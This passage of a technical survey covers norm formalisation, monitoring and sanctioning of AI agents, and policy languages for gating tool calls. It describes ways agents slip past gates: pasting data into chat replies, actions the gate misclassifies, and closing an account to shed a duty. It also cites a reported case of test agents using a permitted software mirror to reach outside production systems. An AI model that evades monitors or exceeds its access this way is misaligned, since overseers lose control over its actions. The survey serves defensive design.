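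The 60-minute limit is also harder to specify if time is continuous. In *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*, Dignum and Kuiper (1998) found that definitions that work when time moves in steps run into several problems when time is continuous, so a different framework is needed. A monitor that reads a log with one entry per minute can avoid these problems. Designers who prefer to write the time limits into the norms can use the logic in *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2021), which attaches time intervals to conditional obligations, includes a reparation operator, and defines satisfaction and violation on traces.

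### When the agent breaks the same rule twice

On trace E, the single notice at 10:40 satisfies G(e → F≤60 n) for both exports. Cranefield and colleagues' operators record two separate expectations, each with the state in which it arose, but the one notice fulfils both. If the company wants a separate notice for each export, it therefore has to match notices to exports as well as distinguish the duties.

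Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, label each violation with its norm, agent and time. They wrote their logic for social simulations, in which agents may litter repeatedly and others react each time. Because the label includes the time, every export is a new violation and stays on record. A violation counts as repaired only if enough repairs have followed to cover it and every earlier violation that was still unrepaired when it happened.

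On trace E, the count goes as follows:

1. At 10:00 there is one unrepaired violation. Between 10:00 and 10:40 there is one notice, so this violation is repaired.
2. At 10:30 there are two unrepaired violations, because the notice hasn't come yet. Between 10:30 and 10:40 there is one notice, which is too few, so the violation of 10:30 remains open.
3. A second notice at 10:50 would bring the count to two and repair it.

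A notice settles the older violation first. If the company thinks one notice can list several exports, this count is wrong, but the decision is now explicit.

Ordinary LTL cannot in general express "every export has its own later notice." Checking this rule requires counting the outstanding notices, and the finite automata that LTL translates into can't do that if the number has no limit. The regular expressions in LDLf don't help, because they also translate into finite automata. If the agent can make at most ten exports an hour, the 60-minute deadline limits the number of outstanding notices, and a very long LTL formula could express the rule.

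Mellema and Dignum's logic can't represent two deadlines for the same norm at once, so a tenant has no duty to pay June's rent until she has paid May's or missed its deadline. Trace E has two such deadlines, at 11:00 and 11:30, so the duty to report the second export would start only after the first notice or the first missed deadline. Mellema and Dignum also leave open whether any procedure can decide if a formula of the logic is valid.

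For an AI agent, matching notices to exports is usually easier if the data records which exports each notice covers. Every export gets an identifier, and every notice must list the identifiers of the exports it covers. For each export, the monitor runs a separate copy of the rule, such as "if export 17, then a notice about export 17 within 60 minutes". The monitor then doesn't need to count exports and notices, and one notice can cover several exports if it lists them all.

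### Deciding rule by rule

A policy doesn't have to be all temporal or all deontic. For each rule, the designer can go through these questions:

1. Is it a maintenance or an achievement obligation? A ban fails at the first bad moment, and "always" expresses it. A duty to act can fail only at a deadline, so it needs one, together with the event that starts the clock.
2. What should happen after a breach? If the only response is an alarm, LTL is enough. If a breach creates a further duty, give the duty its own formula and its own monitor, and don't rely on the verdict for the joint specification.
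3. Can the agent break the rule again before it has made up for the first breach? If so, decide whether one response covers several breaches, and use identifiers if it doesn't.
4. Does another rule depend on whether this one is in force, or on a permission? If so, derive the permission with deontic rules and give the result to the temporal monitor as a fact.
5. Do different people add exceptions? One or two exceptions can go into the condition. Beyond that, defeasible rules with priorities are easier to change and to check.
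6. Does the agent itself need a list of what it must do now? Duties that a program derives, or operators like Exp, provide one. A formula that sorts finished runs does not.

For the export policy, the answers are:

| Rule | Kind | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No export without approval | Maintenance | G¬e with its own monitor, and a log entry for every breach, since the formula reacts only to the first |
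| No false alarms | Maintenance | (¬n U e) ∨ G¬n, or identifiers if the check must continue after the first unapproved export |
| Notice within 60 minutes of an export | Achievement with a deadline | A timed formula for each export |
| Approval permits export | Permission | A condition in the definition of e, until there are more exceptions |
| Suspend access after a missed notice | Achievement that follows a violation | A compensation formula or a rule that refers to Viol, with a deadline; staying suspended is a separate maintenance duty |
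| Export support chats only if permitted to export the records | Maintenance that depends on a permission | A deontic rule that derives the permission, then a temporal check |

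## Monitoring and sanctioning agents in a norm-governed system

The temporal formulas for the export rules take e and n as given, but logs record database queries, file transfers and emails, not "unapproved exports". A program must decide which of these entries the rules are about, and a program must also act when a formula becomes false. Designers of normative multi-agent systems usually assign both jobs to the agents' shared environment rather than to the agents. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2013), in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, favour this separation partly because norms tend to change more often than the actions the environment allows.

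### What an event counts as

Counts-as rules translate raw events into the vocabulary of the norms. The name comes from the philosopher John Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C". Raising a hand counts as a bid in an auction room and as a request to speak in a classroom. For the export policy, a designer might write:

- A transfer of rows from the customer table to an address outside the company's network counts as an export.
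- A signed message from the data owner that names the table and the destination counts as approval.
- An export with no approval in force counts as an unapproved export (e).
- A message in the security officer's incident queue that lists the export's identifier counts as a notice (n).

Nobody can violate a counts-as rule. A manager who approves an export over the phone breaks no rule, but her call doesn't count as approval, so an agent that relies on it commits a breach. OpenAI's email to the public tip-off inbox wouldn't have counted as a notice under the last rule.

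These definitions need the most care where an agent can get the same result by another route. An agent that pastes two hundred customers' addresses into a chat reply has transferred no rows, so the first rule doesn't apply. Exceptions can now go in either the counts-as rules or the norms. It is sensible to use counts-as rules for what an event is (a backup to the company's own server isn't an export) and defeasible rules for what the agent may do (a court order permits an export).

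Some early norm-governed systems defined violations directly through counts-as rules, such as "an unapproved export counts as a violation". Alechina and colleagues point out that such rules, which have no conditions or deadlines, can only mark individual states as bad. A missed notice can't be detected from a single state. At 11:00 nothing is happening on trace A or trace C, and only the history shows that the agent on C has missed a deadline.

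### From activation to expiry

Rule 3 may stay in the policy for years, while the duty to report the 10:00 export begins at 10:00 and ends within hours. A monitor therefore has to store the individual duties as well as the rules.

Roshankish and Fornara's T-Norm model, presented in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, represents when a norm is fulfilled or violated. In one example, a driver who enters Milan's restricted traffic zone between 7:30 and 19:30 must pay 5 euros before midnight. Each entry creates a new record of an obligation, which the driver fulfils by paying before midnight and otherwise violates. With a prohibition, the act itself is the violation. Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release, so a loan during that time violates the prohibition, and reaching the end of the two years without one fulfils it.

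On trace E this model creates two duties, due at 11:00 and 11:30, which Mellema and Dignum's logic could not hold at once.

The duty to report can go through these states:

| Event | State of the duty |
|---|---|
| Unapproved export at 10:00 | Active |
| Notice at 10:40 | Fulfilled |
| No notice by 11:00 | Violated |
| Late notice at 11:20 | Violated, then repaired, if the company accepts late notices |
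| The agent's account closes at 10:30 | Expired, or transferred to somebody else |

Some norm languages attach a "while" condition to each obligation and switch the obligation off when the condition stops holding. This is convenient for the last row, but risky if the agent controls the condition. For example, an agent that can close its own account could escape the duty to report by closing it.

*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) represents how actions create and end duties in the situation calculus, an established logic that describes a situation by the sequence of actions leading to it. For example, unlocking a door creates a duty to lock it, and locking it creates a duty to notify the manager. Other actions, such as walking to the door, don't change any duties. One axiom covers all these cases, so a designer doesn't have to state separately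 that the duty to notify persists after each unrelated action.

The paper's main theorem has three parts: the relevant action creates a duty, the duty persists while nothing fulfils it, and fulfilment ends it. The paper omits the proofs of the first two parts. The duties have no deadlines, so on trace C the agent would owe a notice indefinitely and would never count as in breach under the theorem.

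The proof of the third part has a more serious problem. It shows that after a duty ends, the required thing is false in *every* acceptable situation. But in the paper, as in SDL, whatever is true in all acceptable situations is obligatory, so an agent that has just sent its notice would have a duty not to have sent one. For the duty to end, the notice only needs to be absent from *some* acceptable situation.

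### Blocking the act or responding to it

Regimentation makes violations of a norm impossible, while enforcement by sanction allows them and responds when they occur. Alechina and colleagues model a system as a tree of possible runs. Regimenting a norm deletes every run that violates it, while sanctioning a norm keeps those runs and marks the point of violation with a sanction, which works like a fine or tax.

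Regimentation suits the ban on exports if every route out of the database passes through a gate that can check for approval. The company can't call back exported records, so prevention is better than any later penalty. But the gate also blocks unforeseen cases, such as an urgent legal request that arrives while the approval system is down. A company that wants agents or staff to use judgement in such cases has to leave the violation possible and review it afterwards.

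Duties to act are much harder to regiment, as Roshankish and Fornara note. In a formal model, we can delete every run in which the hour passes without a notice. A real gate can only block actions, which doesn't produce a notice. The closest substitute is to block everything except the notice, but the agent can still do nothing.

*A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes weak from strong compliance in agents that adopt new norms while running. At each step, the agent looks for an action that it would have chosen anyway and that satisfies the norms. If there is none, it may take any other action that satisfies them, including waiting. If no action satisfies them, it stops. An agent that stops to avoid a violation is weakly compliant, and one that satisfies its norms without ever having to stop is strongly compliant.

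In one example, a care robot must leave the room immediately when the patient's family enters, and must hold a device immediately when the physician asks. If both happen at the same time, the robot stops. It is weakly compliant, although the family and the physician would each say it had broken their rule.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent is strongly compliant exactly when none of its runs reaches a state of conflict. In such a state, whatever the agent does next, the norms require an action it can't perform, require one that they also forbid, or require two actions at once. Prohibitions alone never cause a conflict for any agent, since waiting is always allowed. Duties to act don't cause one if each arises only when the agent can perform the action and no two arise together.

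Suppose a maintenance rule forbids all outgoing messages between 10:00 and 11:00. An agent that exports records at 10:00 then cannot meet its reporting deadline without breaking the rule. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' method checks only the next step, which limits computation, so the agent could export the records without warning of the conflict. Comparing the conditions of the duties in advance would reveal the conflict.

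Some language-model agents keep no memory between sessions, so a penalty in one session can't deter them in the next. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, therefore treats sanctions on such agents as containment. The sanctions escalate from warnings through rate limits and suspended privileges to a ban. A rate limit slows down an agent even if it doesn't understand that it is being punished, and a suspension limits the damage it can do. Sanctioning these agents differs little from regimentation, because a suspension after one violation prevents the next.

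### Trace C from the event to the sanction

Alechina and colleagues write a norm as four items: a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. With F for prohibition, the first and third export rules are:

- N1: (⊤, F(e), ⊥, s1). The ban always applies, has no deadline and carries the sanction s1.
- N3: (e, O(n), t, s3). An unapproved export creates a duty to send a notice before t, the timer event 60 minutes later, with sanction s3.

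The trace then runs as follows:

| Time | Log | N1 | N3 | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:59 | Nothing | In force | Not in force | None |
| 10:00 | Rows go to an outside address without approval, which counts as e | Violated | Comes into force | s1 |
| 10:01–10:59 | Nothing relevant | In force again | Stays in force, although e is over | None |
| 11:00 | The timer writes t | In force | Violated | s3 |

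N1 comes back into force at 10:01 because its condition is always true, so the agent would incur a second s1 for a second export. This works only if e is true just at the moment of the transfer. If the designer had defined e as "customer records are outside the network", the agent would incur s1 again every minute until somebody got the records back.

The paper's formula for violation also needs a correction before implementation. As printed, it requires both that the deadline is arriving now and that it has not arrived in any state since the norm came into force, including the current one, which is impossible. Checking the second condition only up to the previous state gives the result that the paper describes in words.

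Total sanctions distinguish most of the traces. A and D have none, B has s1, C has s1 and s3, and E has s1 twice. The count is less reliable when duties overlap. If the agent on trace E had sent no notice, N3 would have come into force at 10:00, then failed and ended at 11:00, so the agent would have received only one s3 for two unreported exports. T-Norm's separate records would show two missed notices.

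In software, s1 and s3 have to trigger actions. The controller might cancel the agent's permission to export at s1, and suspend its access to the database and alert the security officer at s3. The controller doesn't need the agent's cooperation, whereas the rule that an agent must suspend its *own* access after a missed deadline creates another duty, which the agent might also ignore. Using both is reasonable if the controller acts when the agent doesn't. The model allows only physical facts in a norm's condition, so the agent's duty can't refer to s3, and the monitor has to write "deadline missed" into the log as a separate fact.

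Alechina and colleagues' logic is mainly useful before the system runs, when a designer can check that the agent is able to do its job without incurring any sanction, and that every run reaching a bad outcome incurs at least a chosen set of sanctions. If the agent's job is to send a partner company a monthly report, and every run that delivers the report incurs sanction s1, the rules and the job conflict, and the designer should learn this before the system runs. For a single agent, this check is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary LTL model checking. For groups of agents with strategies, it is still in PSPACE.

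### Who owes the duty when an agent delegates

Suppose a main agent hands a task to a sub-agent, and the sub-agent exports the records. The formula On is true if a notice ought to exist, whoever sends it, so it doesn't identify which agent has failed when there is no notice.

Logics of agency add an operator for "agent i sees to it that p". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced these logics in the 1980s. At each moment an agent has several options, each of which leaves only some futures open. The agent sees to it that p if p holds in every future that its choice leaves open, and p was not already certain. With this operator, a duty can be assigned to a particular agent, as in "it ought to be that the main agent sees to it that there is a notice".

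The main agent can't fulfil this duty just by telling the sub-agent to report, because the sub-agent may ignore the message. These logics usually assume that any choice by one agent is compatible with any simultaneous choice by another. So an agent's choice at a given moment can't guarantee that another agent sees to something. The rule "The main agent must ensure that the sub-agent reports" is therefore poorly written. It is better to list acts the main agent controls: pass on the instruction by 10:05, check the incident queue at 10:45, and send the notice itself if the queue is empty.

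Alechina and colleagues also attach every norm to a named agent. They assume that somebody has already divided group duties among individuals, which is the hard part if the policy only requires "the team" to report.

Which agent should bear the duty depends partly on how the system is organised. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, distinguish forward-looking responsibility, the obligation to perform a task, from backward-looking responsibility, which concerns who caused a failure. Here the sub-agent caused the export, but the main agent may still have to report it. Cranefield and Oren also describe a principle from Matteo Baldoni and colleagues that an agent can be accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted. Under this principle, a sub-agent that received the task without the reporting rule would not be accountable for the notice. The delegation message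 should therefore include the rule, and the main agent should keep the duty until the sub-agent accepts it.

Baldoni and colleagues implemented agreements that record who may demand an account from whom, and under what condition. An account is a sequence of events, and an agent can assemble its own account from the accounts of the agents it delegated to. Cranefield and Oren want a less rigid process in which the parties can also argue about the account before anyone decides on a remedy.

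In a fictional earthquake relief mission, a supply robot ran into an unmapped obstacle, and the operator asked why it hadn't requested a new aerial survey. The robot answered that its norms allowed a request only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. Because the robot had followed the rules, a sanction would have been pointless, so the operator changed the norm. The operator also ordered more frequent mapping and postponed the drones' maintenance to make time for it, and a few days later several drones broke down.

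### Four architectures

Electronic institutions were among the first designs for systems that anyone's agent could join. They assume nothing about how an agent works inside and allow only the interactions that the designer has specified. For example, an agent could not export records without approval because the system would not provide that action. Electronic institutions rely entirely on this kind of regimentation, which suits settings like auctions, where the designer can list every legitimate step.

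MOISE describes an organisation through roles, groups and goals, and JaCaMo combines it with a language for programming agents and a shared environment. An agent that takes the role of data handler might also acquire a duty to report exports. *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures* reports that programs interpreting such models directly became heavy and hard to change. It proposes translating the model into a small language of norms, which a simpler program can run.

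In norm-programming languages, the designer writes the counts-as rules and the sanction rules directly. After each action, the interpreter updates the facts, works out what they count as, and applies any resulting sanctions. In *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer connected such a language to a model checker. Their framework can verify an organisation whose agents are written in several programming languages.

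The other architectures place norms around the agent, while norm-aware agents also reason about them. These agents have a belief-desire-intention design, which means they keep explicit lists of what they take to be true, what they want and what they have decided to do. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) describes agents that weigh their goals against norms and sanctions before choosing a plan, and that may violate a norm if they can't otherwise achieve an important goal. If delivering a report is worth 8 to such an agent and sanction s1 subtracts 5, the agent will export the records. The designer can see both numbers and raise the penalty.

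Language models don't provide such numbers. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast the explicitly programmed beliefs and goals of earlier agents with the knowledge in a neural network's weights, which nobody can easily inspect. Enforcement for agents built on language models has to rely on their observable behavior.

*Institutional AI* (2026), which studies collusion between language-model agents in simulated markets, uses a two-part enforcer for this purpose. The Oracle looks for signs of collusion in public data and opens a case with the evidence and the identifier of the broken rule. The Controller can apply only the sanctions that a published document lists for that rule, and it records each case in a log that nobody can edit. The framework paper behind the design, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), argues that the same rules can therefore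 govern agents of any type. For the export policy, this separation means that a faulty detector could still accuse an agent wrongly, but the agent could receive only a sanction listed for the rule it was accused of breaking.

### How many agents have to comply

A set of norms can fail its purpose even if most agents obey. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009), in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, ask which agents have to comply, and how many. Their example has four agents at a conference with one printer, two scanners and three PCs:

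| Agent | Needs at the same time |
|---|---|
| a | Printer and PC |
| b | Printer and scanner |
| c | Scanner and PC |
| d | Scanner |

The norm requires an agent that holds everything it needs to release it all at its next turn. The aim is for every agent to keep getting what it needs. Agents a and b must both comply, because either could keep the only printer forever. At least one of c and d must also comply, because together they could keep both scanners and leave b without one. The aim is met if a, b and either c or d comply. The system's resilience is zero because it can't tolerate an *arbitrary* defector, who might be a or b. If a leaves the conference, compliance by any two of the other three agents is enough, and the resilience rises to one.

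Checking whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, because compliance by more agents can defeat the aim. If the aim is for something to remain possible, one more agent obeying the norms may make it impossible. If the aim must hold on every run, the designer only has to test the case in which the group complies and everyone else ignores the norms, which takes polynomial time.

The two main export rules differ in resilience. If three agents can reach the customer table, one defector is enough to leak it, so the ban has a resilience of zero and is a good candidate for regimentation. If all three agents see every transfer and each must report any unapproved export it sees, the reporting rule has a resilience of two, because one honest agent is enough to report the export.

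### When the monitor sees only part of the trace

Everything so far assumes a complete log. If an event is missing, the monitor may reach the wrong verdict, and the error can go either way:

| Trace | Missing event | What the monitor concludes |
|---|---|---|
| B | The notice | The agent never reported (same as trace C) |
| B | The export | The agent sent a false alarm |
| C | The export | Nothing happened (same as trace A) |
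| D | The approval | The agent made an unapproved export and failed to report it |

The second row is the worst for a company that wants agents to report their own breaches, because the monitor punishes the agent for giving notice and would not have punished it if it had stayed silent.

*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes earlier work that adds monitors or rewrites the norms to fit what the monitors can observe. It proposes instead to reconstruct the unobserved actions from the observed ones, either exhaustively or approximately. For example, a norm might ban agents from exporting a customer table. If a copy turns up on an outside server and only one agent had access to the table, the monitor can infer that this agent exported it. If two agents had access, the monitor can infer that somebody broke the ban, but not who. It would then be defensible to suspend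 both agents temporarily, but not to impose a lasting penalty on either.

Agents can also provide evidence about each other. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) considers systems in which an agent can leave and return under a new identity, which weakens any threat of exclusion. The paper uses ideas from token currencies to give agents a reason to monitor each other. Its simulations support the theory for populations as small as 1,000, though most companies run far fewer agents than that on one database. In the experiments of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents could report each other voluntarily but rarely did, which may have left many violations unreported. The paper suggests compulsory reviews of randomly chosen agents and rewards for accurate reports. It also warns that reports against direct rivals should be weighted differently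 from reports against distant agents.

If the monitor does not detect the 10:00 export until 14:00, the deadlines for the security officer's own duties, such as notifying a regulator, need to run from the time of discovery.

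## Attaching obligations to a language-model agent's tool calls

A language-model agent acts on a company's systems mainly through tool calls, structured requests such as "send this file to this address". The model proposes each call and ordinary software runs it, so a company can put a gate between the two. The gate regiments rule 1 for every export that passes through it. But a gate normally only allows or blocks the calls it receives, so it can't make the agent meet an obligation such as "report it within 60 minutes".

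Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that the industry has put its policy checks in the right place but writes the policies in languages that have no way to state obligations. Their prototype, AgenticRei, uses Rei, a policy language that three of them published in 2003 for networks of small, everyday computers. Rei has permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation.

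### How AgenticRei decides a tool call

Suppose our agent asks to send the customer table to an outside address. AgenticRei handles the request in three steps:

1. **Extract.** Middleware intercepts the call and reduces it to a triple of subject, action and resource: (the agent, export, customer table). It also collects any credentials that came with the request and discards those whose issuer the policy doesn't trust.
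2. **Evaluate.** A separate engine looks up the triple in a database that holds the rules. It returns permit, prohibit or default-deny, along with any duties attached to the permission. Default-deny covers every request that no rule permits, and every internal failure, such as a timeout.
3. **Apply.** On a permit, the middleware runs the call and adds the text of any duty to the result that the agent receives. Otherwise it blocks the call and returns a message about the policy violation.

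The model has no part in the decision, so an attacker who persuades the agent to try an export still gets a refusal. Messages between agents go through the same steps.

One of the paper's examples is close to our rules 1 and 4. An organisation forbids the export of any regulated dataset. A second rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy, and a third ranks this permission above the ban. This is r4 > r1 from the defeasible version of our policy, except that the paper's policy also specifies whose approval counts. Weak permission disappears under default-deny, because an agent may do only what some rule explicitly allows.

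Rules can also refer to classes of things. A ban on reading protected health information covers a genetic test result because a separate hierarchy of terms lists such results as health information. When the company starts holding a new kind of record, someone adds it to the hierarchy without changing the rule.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rei has no tool for checking a policy for conflicts in advance. If somebody forgot to set a priority between two conflicting rules, as in the nightly backup example, nobody might notice until a request triggered both.

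### Duties that come with a permission

Rei attaches a duty to a permission with a construct called a provision. In the paper's software example, an agent may install programs on a managed computer but must notify the chief information security officer. When the agent asks to install a program, the engine permits it, the middleware runs the installation, and the agent learns of the duty from the result. The ObligationManager registers the duty with a deadline and triggers an escalation if the agent doesn't fulfil it in time.

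Joshi and colleagues describe the installation as permitted only if the agent accepts the duty. But the procedure has no step for accepting it, and the agent reads about the duty only after the software is installed.

The payments example combines several rules:

- A payments agent must not make a high-value payment on its own.
- A credential from the treasury authority permits the payment, and this permission outranks the ban.
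- The permitted payment creates a duty to file a Currency Transaction Report, which US law requires for certain large transactions.
- If the other party is on a list of exempt persons, a dispensation waives the report.

Joshi and colleagues write the limit into the policy mainly to guard against what they call authority creep, in which a company gradually relaxes an agent's limits without anyone really deciding to. Raising the limit then requires a change to the policy, which leaves a record.

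The published code doesn't quite match this description. In the text, a report is due for payments above a reporting threshold, but the code requires one for every payment with treasury approval. The 15-day deadline appears only in a comment, so the code doesn't show where the ObligationManager would get it.

In Joshi and colleagues' preliminary measurements on one machine, a complete decision, including looking up duties, took under 10 milliseconds. The engine's query took less than one millisecond, and the rest was HTTP request overhead. That is fast enough to gate tool calls, but the paper doesn't report how many rules were loaded, and an engine on another machine would take longer to reach.

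The prototype only compares the names of credential issuers and doesn't yet verify signatures. Work to connect it to the frameworks companies use to run agents is unfinished. The paper relies on worked examples and reports no trial with live agents, so it gives no evidence of how often an agent that reads "notify the security officer" in a tool result does so.

### What a refused call leaves for contrary-to-duty rules

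A refused call does not violate rule 1. In trace B, the agent asks to export records at 10:00 without approval. If the gate refuses, no records leave the company and rule 3 never applies. If the agent still sends its notice at 10:40, it breaks rule 2, because there is no export to report. Traces B and C both become trace A with a refused request in the log, and only trace D goes ahead as before.

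This is why the duties in AgenticRei's examples follow permitted actions. On trace D, the company might add a duty to record the recipient within an hour of an approved export. That duty is conditional but not contrary-to-duty, since the agent has done nothing wrong. It is also much easier to formalise, because the proof of Chisholm's contradiction starts from a ban on the act that triggers the duty, and an approved export is not banned.

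Contrary-to-duty rules still matter in three situations.

**The gate misses the action.** When an agent pastes customers' addresses into a chat reply, as in the earlier example, no call looks like an export. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites a real case from July 2026, when OpenAI tested agents without direct internet access. The agents used a software mirror they were allowed to access as a message channel, and went on to reach the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

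The gate can misclassify an action. If the extractor labels a transfer to a contractor's server as a backup, the engine may permit it. AgenticRei's audit record would then show a permitted action and the version of the policy in force, but not that the label was wrong.

An agent that makes an approved export but never records the recipient has an overdue duty. AgenticRei's escalation handles this, but its code is outside the Rei policy. If that code suspends the agent's access, nobody can check the suspension together with the rest of the rules.

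A provision can't help with the first two. Rule 3 is about exports without approval, and the policy has no permission for those to which anyone could attach a duty. The engine has either never seen the call or has permitted it under another description. Rule 3 therefore needs a second program that detects exports from other evidence, such as database and network logs, and registers the duty itself. Without that program, the traces come out as follows:

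| Trace | The gate recognises the export | The gate misses the export |
|---|---|---|
| B | It refuses the call; a notice would be a false alarm | The agent breaks rule 1 and fulfils rule 3, but its notice looks like a false alarm |
| C | It refuses the call; no notice is due | The agent breaks both rules, and nothing happens at 11:00 because no program registered the duty |
| D | It permits the call and registers any attached duty | The agent breaks no rule, but no program registers the attached duty |

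Misclassification can happen without a clever agent. Lee and Lee, who study the exchange of trade documents between companies, tested 90 planned edits to a data-sharing agreement. Six edits changed only the classification of a field. Each of the six changed who could get access and narrowed a duty without changing the policy's text, so an automatic check for text changes let them through. Lee and Lee conclude that reclassifying data needs the same human review as rewriting a rule, and that an agent may draft a policy but must never be able to publish one that binds it.

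### What XACML, ODRL, Rego and Cedar can express

Joshi and colleagues write that they know of no production engine that attaches a duty to a permission in this way. Whether that is right depends on what counts as "in this way."

XACML, an access-control language standardized by OASIS, separates the decision point, which evaluates the policy, from the enforcement point, which allows or blocks the request. A decision can include obligations, which are actions the enforcement point must perform. The enforcement point must deny access unless it understands and can discharge all of them. XACML is stricter here than AgenticRei, which runs the installation first and leaves the duty to the agent.

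A policy writer can also attach an XACML obligation to a refusal. For the export policy, the enforcement point could alert the security officer whenever it blocks an export. The company then learns of attempted exports without requiring the agent to report them.

But XACML doesn't define specific obligations, so policy writers and those who run the enforcement point have to agree on what each one means. An obligation can also get lost, because the engine returns obligations only from rules it evaluated. If it stops at the first rule that permits a request, an obligation in a later rule never reaches the enforcement point. Joshi and colleagues fairly criticize XACML for not tracking an obligation through its life cycle, but their abstract goes too far in treating XACML as a language for permissions and prohibitions only.

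ODRL comes closest to the logics in the earlier sections. It began as a language for digital rights, such as permission to play a song, and W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) made it a web standard. A duty attached to a permission is a precondition. In the standard's example, a listener has to pay five euros before playing the track, so a notice to the security officer would have to go out before the installation. For violations, ODRL has two constructs:

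- A **remedy** is a duty that applies once somebody has broken a prohibition. In the standard's example, a company that indexes a dataset against the rules must then anonymise it.
- A **consequence** is an extra duty that applies when somebody fails to fulfil a duty. The original duty remains in force as well.

An ODRL remedy is a contrary-to-duty obligation, though Joshi and colleagues don't discuss it when they compare ODRL with Rei. We can write rule 1 as a prohibition on exporting, with the breach notice as its remedy. This gives the right duty on traces B and C, but fulfilling the remedy sets the prohibition back to "not infringed". At 10:41 on trace B the ban therefore has the same status as on trace A, so a company that wants to count breaches needs its own log. A remedy also can't have a consequence, so the drafter can't attach the rule about suspending access after a missed notice,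 as they could with ⊗, which allows chains of any length.

ODRL also allows only one conflict setting for the whole policy. The drafter can let permissions win, let prohibitions win, or keep the default, under which any conflict voids the policy. With the default, the conflict between rules 1 and 4 on trace D would void the entire policy. If permissions win, approval works as intended, but any permission added later also overrides the prohibitions it conflicts with.

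ODRL added the remedy fairly late. In a 2016 W3C draft, prohibitions could not have duties. The language's meaning is also still unsettled. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) found that the few earlier attempts at a formal semantics were partial or dealt with older versions, and offered its own. A draft from a W3C group describes how a program should evaluate ODRL policies, but it only mentions remedies and consequences, without working through an example of either. Two programs could therefore follow the standard and still produce different results for trace B.

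Companies that exchange data through shared infrastructure, known as data spaces, write their agreements in ODRL. Lee and Lee report that one widely used implementation refuses transfers that the agreement doesn't allow, but has no component that carries out the duties. They add that another family of data-space systems already enforces duties in production, which is further evidence against the broad version of Joshi and colleagues' claim.

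According to Joshi and colleagues, security guidance from an industry coalition recommends the policy languages Rego and Cedar for tools that agents call. Neither language has a construct for duties. A Rego policy can return structured data as well as yes or no, so a developer could have it return a list of duties, but the program that called the policy engine would need its own code to handle the list.

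Cedar is narrower. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes two effects, permit and forbid, which apply to a given user, action and resource under given conditions. In its example, a user named John may process refunds below $500. AWS sells a gateway for agents that uses Cedar, and its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the gateway's general release in March. The gateway checks each tool call against the policies and allows or denies it. A June update added content filters, but the gateway still allows or denies each request, as Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) describes.

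An AWS customer can still impose a duty that follows a permitted call by writing the duty as code. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a reposted AWS guide, explains that the gateway can run custom functions before or after each tool call. One of these could email the security officer after every installation. The drawback is that automated reasoning tools can then analyse only the part of the policy written in Cedar, not the part in the function.

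| Language | Duty after a permitted act | Duty after a violation | Who carries out the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | No | No | – |
| Rego | Only as data that the caller interprets | Only as data that the caller interprets | The calling program |
| XACML 3.0 | Yes | No, but a refusal can carry a duty | The enforcement point |
| ODRL 2.2 | Only as a separate obligation; a duty on a permission comes first | Yes, for one step | The party named in the rule |
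| Rei, in AgenticRei | Yes, with a deadline | An escalation outside the policy | The agent |

Other recent designs besides AgenticRei return obligations with a decision. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a policy can allow an action with obligations that stay attached when the agent delegates the task. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) also returns obligations, such as logging and notification, but leaves the surrounding software to carry them out. These designs suggest that several groups see the same gap, but they don't yet show that companies will pay to fill it.

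### Guards based on triggers and temporal logic

Other guards for language-model agents mostly try to stop bad actions. *AgentSpec* (2025) lets developers write rules with a trigger, conditions and a response, and hooks them into LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. A developer can write the conditions as code or have a language model generate them. Progent, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, also uses fixed rules outside the model, limiting an agent to the tool calls it needs. Joshi and colleagues note that neither system supports duties or can reason about classes of things.

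ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents and turns them into LTL constraints. It then uses probabilistic inference to judge the agent's whole sequence of actions. A constraint such as G(e → F n) could express our reporting rule, which a gate that checks one call at a time cannot express. But ShieldAgent's verdict is an estimate, while AgenticRei always gives the same verdict for the same request and rules.

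*Sapien* (2026) is between the two. It generates a policy from the user's request and compiles it into an automaton that tracks earlier calls, so whether it allows an action can depend on what the agent has already done. When it refuses a call, it tells the agent which argument failed which test.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five "obligations" in a temporal logic and checks them against recorded agent runs. Each one requires an approval, or something like it, before a risky act such as sending data outside the company, so in our terms they are bans with an exception. They cover rules 1 and 4 but not rule 3. The simplest version accepts any earlier approval, so on trace D an approval for one table would also cover the export of another. A more precise version ties the approval to a particular object and a time window.

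### Issuing a duty and discharging it

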